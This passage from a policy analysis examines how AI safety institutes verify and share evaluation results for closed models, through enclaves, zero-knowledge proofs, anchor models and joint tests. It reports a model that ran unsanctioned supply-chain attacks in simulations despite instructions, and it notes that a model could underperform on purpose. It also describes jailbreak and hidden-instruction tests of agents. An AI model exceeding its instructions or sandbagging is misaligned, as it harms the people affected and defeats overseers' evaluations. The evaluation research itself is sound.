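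The Google trial also fell short of the full design. Gemini relied on proprietary code that Google could not easily replace, so AVERI could not check all of it, even through the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build requires private signing keys.

The trial's biggest weakness was that Google owned the model, ran the cloud computers and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects an evaluator as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this trial, the evaluators also had to trust Google, whose model they were testing, at several points. An independent cloud provider and verification service would make the evidence stronger.

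It is also unclear how well the method works for larger models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 percent, a figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running large models entirely inside enclaves as impractical because of memory limits and slower performance. Both could be right, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models need many connected chips. Trask and colleagues leave multi-chip setups for future work. Testing a model on a simulated network attack would be harder still, because the whole simulated network would have to run inside the protected system or exchange data with it.

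### Proving that a score came from a particular model

An attestation can also help an institute that took no part in the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that runs a test and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave can check that the model's hash matches the one in the statement.

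A hash of the tested checkpoint would have helped readers of UK AISI's April results on Mythos Preview, because the stronger May checkpoint would have had a different one. But a hash only identifies a file, so the company still has to say which hash belongs to the model it sells and let users check that it serves that version.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into an enclave on ordinary processors. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (Their summary gives a factor of 21.7, but that matches the cost of ordinary processors without an enclave.) At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, a single attempt using 100 million tokens would cost $5,800. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on graphics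 processors to reduce the extra cost to perhaps a factor of five, and the Google trial suggests that it can be much lower for a small model.

To use a zero-knowledge proof, a company first publishes a hash of its model's weights. It then computes a mathematical proof that a model with this hash produced a particular output from a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

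Early versions of these proofs were slow to produce. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) reports that one proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to produce and less than three seconds to check. A long answer needs a proof for every token.

Proofs now work for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a newer system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper also proposes a check that takes milliseconds, but its proof includes some of the model's weights, which a company may not want to reveal.

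*Sable* (2026) reports proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters, and the proving time works out to roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. At that rate, proving a 100-million-token attempt would take about 18 to 28 days on one graphics processor. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. According to the same comparison, another system, FlashProve, does hide them and has handled a much larger model in a similar time per parameter in use. That result was for short inputs of 1,024 tokens, and a long hacking test would probably take more time per token.

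Some published figures also need careful reading. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured complete proofs only for very small model layers and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026) described zero-knowledge proofs as "prohibitive" and enclaves as the efficient alternative. The later results make proofs look more feasible, but enclaves are still more practical for a large model.

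Proofs also cover less of the procedure than enclaves can. South and colleagues could prove which code a model had written, but found it much harder to prove, without revealing the code, that it had passed its tests. An institute proving a hacking result would have the same problem with every command the model sent to the simulated network.

### Why no proof covers effort

An attestation or a proof is evidence only about the test that someone ran, so it can't fully establish the effort claim, which also covers tests that nobody ran. A proof can confirm a successful attempt, and one success is enough to show that a model can do something. To show that the model can't do it, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool and computing budget that might have worked.

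An attested score can be accurate and still understate what a model can do. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent in the enclave on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on a graphics processor, and its developer had reported 66.7 percent. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two scores to prompting, because the developer had shown the model five worked examples first. A receiver who took an attested score of 51.4 percent as the model's limit would be about 15 points too low.

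South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The proof would still be valid if the model underperformed on purpose or the test contained a mistake. For example, an attestation of the Zero Energy test would have confirmed the hash of the misconfigured network.

A receiving institute can still gather evidence about the testers' effort. It can ask for scores at several computing budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, as Mythos Preview's progress was in April, the testers haven't found the model's limit. The institute can also read failed attempts for signs of broken tools, or send its own prompts for the testers to run. These checks can reveal insufficient effort but can't prove that the effort was sufficient.

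### What each method needs from the company

The table shows how far each method supports each claim about the closed model.

| Method | Identity | Procedure | Reporting | Effort | Needed from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Weakly | Yes, if complete | Yes, if complete | Partly | Consent to share transcripts |
| Anchor model | No | Partly | No | Partly | Nothing for the anchor itself |
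| Sealed test | Partly, if the model succeeds | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Permission to run another institute's tasks and return the answers |
| Double-blind enclave | Yes, if the company confirms the hash | Yes | Yes | No | The model in an enclave, plus legal and code review |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the company confirms the hash | For the model's answers | Yes | No | A published hash and the computing to produce proofs |

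A receiving institute can't get answers with an enclave's attestation by buying ordinary access to a model, so for now each test that relies on attestation needs its own arrangement with the developer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services that sell access to AI models, offers such answers through its normal interface. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* adds that the systems for managing the necessary signing keys don't yet exist for AI on a commercial scale.

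Institutes that already trust each other may not need this much protection. Honest mistakes are probably a bigger risk between them than deception, and they can catch many mistakes with little effort by using an anchor model and a sample of transcripts. Enclaves make more sense when the tasks are too sensitive to show the company, or when a government that distrusts the tester has to rely on the score.

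If companies gave both testers and customers the version identifiers that Bucknall and colleagues suggest, the less demanding methods would also become more useful. A receiving institute could notice when a result came from a different version than the one customers use, though the identifiers wouldn't prove that a company was honest.

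## Whether wider sharing makes companies less willing to be tested

Nearly every way of checking a shared result requires help from the company that built the model. Companies that object to the sharing may withhold that help, and perhaps also the access that institutes need to run the tests. Adan and colleagues raised this worry in 2024, just before the Network first met, and it is still the main argument against sharing widely.

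The argument has four premises:

1. Companies give access voluntarily and can take it away.
2. When an institute passes a result on, the company is more exposed to leaks, rivals, regulators and bad publicity.
3. The exposure grows with each recipient.
4. Companies respond by giving less access, later access or less information.

The first three could all be true without sharing doing much harm, because a company may dislike the exposure and still find testing worthwhile.

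### How free companies are to refuse

Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that UK AISI had tested the models without legal powers. Officials said companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading", and hoped a promised law would make it easier to work with more companies. Britain still had no such power in 2026, so companies could still refuse to be tested.

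In 2024, months before the Network first met, *Safety first?*, a critique from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the access it requested to their newest models before release. Companies evidently had reasons to hold back before there was a ten-member network to share results with, and the same reasons could explain later refusals.

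A company that refuses to be tested also loses the testers' help in making its models safer. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that their feedback helps it resist sophisticated misuse. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, tells companies what it has found, and they try to fix the problems and report back.

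A company that refuses testing loses more if the institute is good at finding problems. UK AISI can therefore probably share more without losing access than a new institute that has never found a serious flaw. The American institute has a different advantage, because after the export controls of June 2026 an American company would be reluctant to refuse its own government.

### What companies have said about being tested

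Companies have commented publicly on government testing since 2023, and security was an early theme. Anthropic (2023) told the US telecommunications agency NTIA that auditors should be able to protect valuable intellectual property, because its theft could threaten national security. It also wanted assessments to be "robust but lightweight".

In February 2024, companies reportedly pressed UK AISI to speed up its tests. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). Sharing results with more institutes would add to this uncertainty, because companies also wouldn't know how each of the others would respond to a bad result.

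Companies have also complained about having to deal with many governments. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned of fragmented AI policies at a conference covered in IAPP's *AIGG 2024 some closing thoughts on AI regulation* (2024), though he was talking about regulation in general. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national safety regime in the United States, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced systems. That proposal is mainly about differences between American states, but the same complaint would apply if ten national institutes each wanted their own test.

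Sharing could reduce this burden. In *Third party testing* (2024), Anthropic proposed that countries develop shared standards and experiment with mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests. A country can hardly accept another's test without seeing at least part of the result. Thurnherr makes the related point that institutes sharing information can align their methods and spare companies conflicting demands.

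These statements are imperfect evidence of what companies would do. A company lobbying for lighter rules has reason to exaggerate the burden of testing, and it may raise its worries about confidentiality only in private negotiations. Still, the complaints about delay and duplication suggest that companies might accept more sharing in exchange for fewer tests. Whether they would gain from this trade depends on how many tests sharing replaces.

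### An illustration of leaks and saved tests

Suppose one institute tests an unreleased model and shares the result with the nine other members of the Network. Each of the ten has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented.) Sharing raises the chance of at least one leak from 2 percent to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent.

Now suppose that the nine other institutes would each have tested the model themselves, and that the shared result makes those tests unnecessary. If T is what one test costs the company and L is what a leak costs it, the company gains as long as:

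9T > (0.98 − 0.98^10) × L, which means L < 55T (approximately)

If each test takes $100,000 of staff time, the company comes out ahead unless a leak would cost it more than about $5.5 million.

If the nine institutes would never have had access, however, sharing saves the company nothing and only adds risk. The cases in between depend on how many tests it replaces:

| Institutes that would otherwise have run their own test | Highest leak cost at which the company still gains |
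|---|---|
| 9 | about 55 tests |
| 3 | about 18 tests |
| 1 | about 6 tests |
| 0 | none |

Most members of the Network had no early access to the leading American models in 2026, so the last two rows are the most realistic for unreleased models. If a company was only going to allow one or two tests, telling it that sharing will spare it nine won't persuade it.

The calculation overstates the leak risk from sharing with institutes that would otherwise have run their own tests, because they could have leaked their own results. For those institutes, replacing a test with a shared result may add no leak risk.

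For a company worried about leaks, the number of recipients can also matter less than how secure they are. Suppose nine of the ten institutes each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the result and the tenth has a 10 percent chance. The total risk of a leak is about 14 percent, but leaving out the tenth institute reduces it to about 4 percent.

The Straits Times reported in December 2026 that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. All three have institutes in the Network. The report doesn't mention stolen test results, but a company could reasonably ask what security each recipient has. It should ask the testing institute too, since results can leak from there even if they are never shared.

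The harm from a leak depends on what the institute shared. Thurnherr warns that leaked evaluation results could lead rivals or malicious actors to research directions they hadn't considered. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could do that, but a warning to update some software probably couldn't. In *Britain sets AI safety standards*, Granados Hernández interviewed an expert named Bradley, who could imagine sharing warnings even with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. A company might accept such a warning but object strongly to sending China the test report.

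Onward sharing also adds little publicity once a result is public. If UK AISI publishes a bad score, everyone can read it, so sending Singapore a private copy makes no difference. The argument about extra recipients therefore applies mainly to unpublished results and to details that institutes leave out of public reports.

### The EU AI Office as scientist and regulator

Most members of the Network can do little to a company after reading a bad result about its model. The EU AI Office can do more because it enforces the AI Act. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documentation from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91), evaluate the models itself (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide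 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose UK AISI shares a result with the Network for scientific purposes. It shows that a model on sale in the EU gives substantial help with cyberattacks, although the developer has told the AI Office that its own tests found no serious risk. The office could use the British result in at least three ways:

- as evidence in a case against the company
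- as a lead, by demanding the company's own test records or evaluating the model itself
- as background, when deciding which kinds of risk to examine first across all companies

An agreement could forbid the first use but could hardly forbid the second, because the office would then be using its legal powers to gather its own evidence. A company afraid of enforcement would have good reason to worry about both.

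Article 78 gives companies only limited reassurance. It requires the authorities that apply the Act to protect confidential information they obtain in their work, including trade secrets. That limits whom the office may tell, but what the office itself may do with the information is a separate matter. It is also less clear how the article applies to a report that a foreign institute sends through a scientific network.

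One solution would be to separate the scientific staff who take part in the Network from the staff who investigate companies, and to give shared reports only to the scientific staff. Companies would have to trust that separation. It would also defeat part of the purpose of sharing, because the officials who most need to know about a dangerous model would hear about it last.

Sharing a British result with the office may expose a company less than it seems to, though, because the office can already ask for documents and evaluate a model. The risk is mainly to a company whose own account was wrong or incomplete, and from the public's point of view, protecting that company is a poor reason for secrecy. Sharing could still make companies less willing to let UK AISI test their models, because even a company with nothing to hide may fear a long investigation.

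Outside results could be especially useful to the office because, as Martino Lena points out, enforcement actually runs through a voluntary code of practice, which leaves companies a lot of freedom to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, for example, it counted refusals as successes so that it wouldn't mistake unwillingness for inability. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but another tester might choose differently. An independent score would help the office see how much such choices matter, and the company might have to defend a choice that nobody had questioned before.

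Governments have rarely taken binding action on adverse findings so far. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, academia and evaluation organisations and found 211 adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks. Policymakers had documented uptake of 40 of these findings, and only one case involved binding action.

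A company could take some comfort from these numbers, but the reports date from March 2023 to August 2026, the month the EU's enforcement powers began. The study also used public documents, so it could have missed private warnings that changed a government's actions. Companies deciding whether to allow a test in 2027 will care more about the AI Office's first few cases than about this record.

### How companies have responded so far

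Thurnherr expects that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares too widely, unless the law compels them to provide it. The institute may not notice, because it doesn't always know what to ask for. This step in the argument has the least direct evidence. Companies that no longer trust the institute could also delay access by two weeks or leave out a technical document, and outsiders would rarely hear about it.

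Anthropic kept cooperating after the first published case of the British and American institutes sharing results. In November 2024 the institutes shared results from parallel pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic still gave UK AISI access to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026. But both institutes had tested the Sonnet model, so Anthropic had already accepted each as a tester. It might have reacted differently if they had sent the results to an institute it didn't know.

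The loss of access in September 2026 gives the worry little support, because neither reported explanation involves UK AISI passing results to other institutes. The reported cause was the White House's request that American officials test new models first. Before that request became public, British officials had seen Anthropic's decision not to share Mythos 5.1 as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

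The episode suggests that the objection to wider sharing could also come from a government. If Washington worried about Britain having an American model too early, it could also worry about Britain sending nine governments a list of what the model can break into. Washington might then press a company to cut off the tester, even if the company was happy with the sharing. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2026, and the administration had reportedly reversed its original request by mid-October.

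UK AISI's work on OpenAI's Astra models is a more direct test of how a company reacts to bad publicity. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and on 28 September it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack targets software that many other people rely on. The model completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Rivals, regulators and journalists could all read this unflattering result about OpenAI's flagship model less than four weeks after its launch.

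By 1 December, UK AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This presumably required OpenAI's help, so OpenAI evidently didn't respond to the September report by cutting the institute off. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested the model before release, or had as much time and supporting information as it had for GPT-6 Astra.

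The case also has little to do with private sharing between institutes. OpenAI probably knew from experience that UK AISI publishes some of its findings, and may have accepted that as part of the arrangement. It might object much more to UK AISI giving the transcripts to another government. The White House's request also became public only four days before the report, so OpenAI had other reasons that autumn to consider its relations with the British and US governments.

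These cases are evidence against the claim that companies will withdraw from testing as soon as an unfavourable result becomes public. They provide almost no evidence on whether companies would give less to a testing institute that routinely passed unpublished results to nine others. For now, institutes have better grounds for sharing scores after a model's release than for sharing detailed findings before it.

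### Why a few cases cannot settle the matter

A company's continued cooperation after one bad result is published is only weak evidence that publication doesn't discourage cooperation. Suppose companies normally refuse 10 percent of requests for access, and an unflattering publication doubles this to 20 percent. They would still grant access 80 percent of the time after such a publication, compared with 90 percent if publication made no difference.

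Counting refusals is unlikely to show for many years whether wider sharing makes companies less willing to be tested. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10 to 20 percent, someone would need roughly 200 requests from before sharing widened and another 200 from after. By May 2026 the American institute had completed just over 40 evaluations.

Motives are also hard to infer from single decisions. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and that, within days, its chief executive committed the company to accepting outside evaluators embedded in its work. Each decision could have come from good faith, commercial judgement, outside pressure or all three. Someone who saw only one of the decisions might conclude that Anthropic was becoming less willing to be tested, or more willing, depending on which one they saw.

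The terms of testing agreements would be better evidence than a count of refusals, because companies could become less willing to be tested and still agree to it. If the Network changed its rules on sharing, researchers could compare the agreements that companies signed before and after the change. They could check whether companies asked for more redactions or shorter tests, refused to supply model versions without safeguards, or limited the use of results to one country.

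A comparison group would help separate the effect of the sharing rule from other causes. Suppose institutes in the Network used to get an average of 15 business days with a model before its release, but get only 8 after agreeing to share all scores. Over the same period, the average for private evaluators, whom the rule doesn't cover, falls from 15 days to 12. Faster product launches might explain the 3 days that both groups lost, and the rule could explain the other 4 that the institutes lost. The institutes could then consider whether wider sharing was worth losing 4 days of testing.

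The Trump administration's renegotiation of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic could have provided a useful comparison, but the texts are not public. Even if they were, the effect of any sharing clause would be hard to isolate, because the administration also wanted the agreements to fit its own priorities. Changing only the sharing terms would be much more informative. Institutes could try this on a small scale, for example by asking two companies to allow post-release sharing with three named recipients for a year.

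Until then, institutes could record the date of each request, the date they got access, the model version, the state of its safeguards, the number of testing days and any reason the company gave for a limit. They could publish the averages and keep company names confidential. They would need to read the reasons carefully, since a company may cite confidentiality when its engineers are too busy.

### What compulsory access would change

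If companies were legally required to let an institute test their models, they could no longer refuse testing in response to wider sharing of the results. Thurnherr accepts that good relations with companies would matter less if the British and American institutes could compel companies to provide information. The case for restricting what those institutes share would then be weaker, although the security risks would remain.

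Companies have themselves asked for some mandatory requirements. In its 2023 comment, Anthropic wanted testing by outside red teams to be a condition of releasing advanced AI systems. In June 2026 it proposed letting governments block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

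OpenAI followed in September by calling for mandatory national rules in the United States, including evaluations before a model is deployed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These proposals make it less plausible that the leading companies object to testing as such. A duty that also binds competitors is easier to accept than a voluntary test that only one company undergoes. But a company can support mandatory testing at home and still object to its government sending the results abroad.

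One drawback of requiring companies to be tested is that governments might not be ready to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on things that don't yet exist, including evaluation methods for severe risks and certified assessors. Building them would take several years. If a law required tests before then, companies could pass a weak test and present the pass as proof of safety.

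Mandatory testing could also turn into a licensing system, in which a company needs government permission for each release. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks this is less likely if a civilian agency does the testing and most of it is unclassified. Ball worried that the classified process in President Trump's executive order could become a licensing system in practice. Classification would also make the results much harder to share with other institutes.

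A legal duty to provide a model doesn't guarantee useful cooperation either. A company could hand over the required version on the last permitted day, answer each question literally and volunteer nothing. Under the voluntary arrangements, companies have told UK AISI about known vulnerabilities that an outsider might not have thought to ask about. A law could demand such details, but the institute would have trouble proving that a company had left something out.

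Most institutes also belong to countries whose markets are too small to compel companies to submit to testing. If Kenya required American companies to submit every new model, a company could stop selling there, and Kenya would lose the product without getting to test it. The EU has more leverage because its market is much larger. But even a government with a large market can't easily overcome a restriction by the company's home government. If Britain had demanded Mythos 5.1 while Washington insisted that it stay in the United States, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of them.

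Legal powers can also make sharing harder, because they usually come with duties of secrecy. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have suitable confidentiality arrangements with it. Most of the other institutes in the Network are not regulators, so this provision may not cover them. If the AI Office used its powers to test a model, it might be less free to tell Canada's institute the result than UK AISI would be after a voluntary test.

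A law could avoid part of this problem by settling the sharing terms in advance. It might require companies to provide the release version of a model for a fixed number of days, and allow the institute to send scores and urgent warnings to named foreign partners. Deeper access, such as fine-tuning or the company's internal test reports, could remain voluntary and subject to stricter confidentiality. Companies would then have a reason to keep cooperating where their help matters most, and the institute would no longer risk losing all access by sharing a score. Such a law could have the most effect in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In October 2026 the country's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but this duty is much narrower than providing the models for testing.

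## When a second test is waste and when it is a check

Institutes usually have a limited number of days to test a model before its release, whether the company gives access voluntarily or because a law requires it. If two institutes spend those days on the same test, the second may learn almost nothing. But if no test is repeated, every country that relies on the first result also relies on any mistakes in it.

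In the invented hacking test with 20 simulated networks, a second institute would produce a duplicate if it ran the same model on the same networks, with the same prompts and scoring program. If one network had a broken file server, the model would fail there both times and the scores would still agree. A replication is a second test that can go wrong in different ways, for example because another team built its own networks and graded the attempts by hand. Most real second tests fall between a duplicate and a replication.

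### How much a second test improves the estimate

Suppose a single test is typically off by 10 percentage points, counting everything that can distort the score: luck, unrepresentative tasks, weak prompts and grading mistakes. If an institute averages k such tests, the typical error of the average is:

10 × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two tests. It is 1 if the tests are always wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and 0 if their errors are unrelated. For two tests, r = 0.9 gives 10 × √(1.9/2), or about 9.7 points, and r = 0.2 gives 10 × √(1.2/2), or about 7.7 points.

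| Correlation r | Error with two tests | Error with ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Even a hundred tests with a correlation of 0.9 would leave an error of about 9.5 points, the same as two tests with a correlation of 0.8.

The correlation, r, depends on how much of the error the tests share. If tasks, prompts and grading contribute 9.5 points of error and luck contributes 3.2, their squares are roughly 90 and 10, which add up to 100, the square of the 10-point total error. A duplicate test repeats the error from tasks, prompts and grading, and only the luck differs, so r is 90/100, or 0.9. With new tasks or new graders, the tests share less of the error, so r is lower.

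Duplicates also tend to agree whether or not they are right. If each test is typically off by 10 points and r is the correlation between their errors, the typical gap between two scores is 10 × √(2(1 − r)). That is about 4.5 points for duplicates (r = 0.9) and 12.6 points for replications (r = 0.2). Two duplicates that give 25 and 27 percent could easily both be 10 points too low. The same agreement between two replications would be better evidence, because their scores usually differ more.

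The formula assumes the tests are equally accurate. If the second test has an error of 25 points, unrelated to the first test's error, the simple average is off by about 13 points, which is worse than using the first test alone. Averaging is also a mistake if one team was better at getting the model to perform. An institute that wants to know the model's best performance should then use the higher score, provided the model didn't cheat.

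An institute will rarely know r, because measuring the errors requires knowing the true value. It can still make the errors differ by changing the tasks, the tools and software, the people who do the elicitation, or the graders. The Network's joint tests are the best public evidence of how much these choices matter.

### Three institutes and one maths test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in a pilot exercise reported by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Two of them used the same examples, but the scores still differed by more than five points.

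The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found the cause. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the British 94.8 and the American 96.4.

This looked almost like a duplicate, but it exposed an error because the teams' programs differed. If the other two teams had copied Singapore's program and settings, all three would probably have reported about 90 percent.

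The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions. Its score was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom. The American and British teams reported margins of error of only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Running the British version again would have reduced its margin of error but would not have explained the 9.4-point gap between the British and American scores.

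The members concluded that small differences in method can have large effects. They discussed fixing methods in advance, agreeing on how to report negative results, and giving a range of scores for different levels of elicitation. They acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the aim was to learn how to test together.

The American team also tested the model in 14 languages and found it much weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But all the worked examples were in English, so part of the weakness may have come from the test. The members thought native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

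### When repeated runs agree and graders don't

The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, was mainly about language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes produced over 6,000 newly translated prompts in five harm categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

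On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results in every language. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

Another AI model graded the answers first, and people who knew the languages then reviewed them. The team had run the Japanese prompts twice and found the results consistent. Yet the human graders disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. The most common reason was that the AI grader accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. A third run with the same grader would have been no more likely to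 reveal this error.

Some human graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. Two graders can also disagree without either being wrong. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those laws, some of the requests were no longer malicious.

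In a separate part of the exercise, on hacking, UK AISI ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, including one that France had developed for its own use, making 130,800 attempts in total. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used the same software, which saved review time compared with the pilot. But using the same prompts and software also removed the kind of difference that had exposed the error in the pilot.

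A joint exercise can contain fewer separate tests than participants. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record and found that all ten members contributed to the second exercise, but only Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia are recorded as running a model. The others translated, graded or helped with the analysis.

### Agents, broken tasks and a follow-up

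The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates its publication to July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on hacking.

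For the first set, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful task, ignore a malicious instruction hidden in its material, or complete a harmless task safely. One agent passed 46 percent of the time on average and the other 23 percent.

This time two AI models graded the agents' work, and both did poorly. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The models usually disagreed with the humans most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They tended to be too lenient, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter than the humans.

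Some variations in test settings mattered little. Korea's institute tested one agent five times at each of eleven temperature settings and found no significant difference in safety.

In the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran two open-weight models on the benchmarks Intercode and Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. The better model solved 67.5 percent of the Intercode tasks but 10.5 percent of the Cybench ones. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on either model. Higher temperatures made one model worse, though the report's analysis and its list of key findings are inconsistent about which one.

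Extending the same tests also soon brought little benefit. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.

Some tasks were broken. On one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts. An agent had tried to download a file that the test environment couldn't reach, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Another task gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found possible faults of this kind in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. Repeating the same test would have reproduced these faults, which the teams found by reading the transcripts.

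The members concluded that testers should run quick trials to find good settings for each model, set the token limit high enough that more tokens no longer help, and make sure every task can be solved.

The institutes of Singapore and Korea followed up one of the findings in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The agents had sometimes mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them, so the two institutes wrote 12 routine office-style tasks covering five kinds of leakage risk. New tasks can show whether a finding depended on the original tasks. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint test by the whole Network after its third joint test.

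### Whether the lessons hold for closed models

Nearly all the models in these exercises were open-weight, so any member with enough computing power could have run them without a company's permission. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, though the documents don't show whether this was their choice. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and related crimes for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them.

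The lessons about prompts and graders probably apply to closed models too, since someone still has to write the prompts and judge the answers. One of the two agents in the fraud and leakage tests was a closed model. The specific settings are less likely to apply. Five million tokens were more than enough for the two open-weight models in 2025, but Mythos Preview was still making progress near 100 million in 2026. Seah and colleagues warned that a limit high enough for their models could be too low for more capable ones.

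Closed models also add a source of shared error. Institutes can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so a fault in one setup needn't affect the others. With a closed model, they usually depend on the same company's servers. If the company accidentally left a safety filter on or supplied an older version, two institutes would both underestimate what the model can do, even if they used different tasks. Comparing their scores on an open-weight anchor model wouldn't reveal the problem.

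### The joint British and American tests

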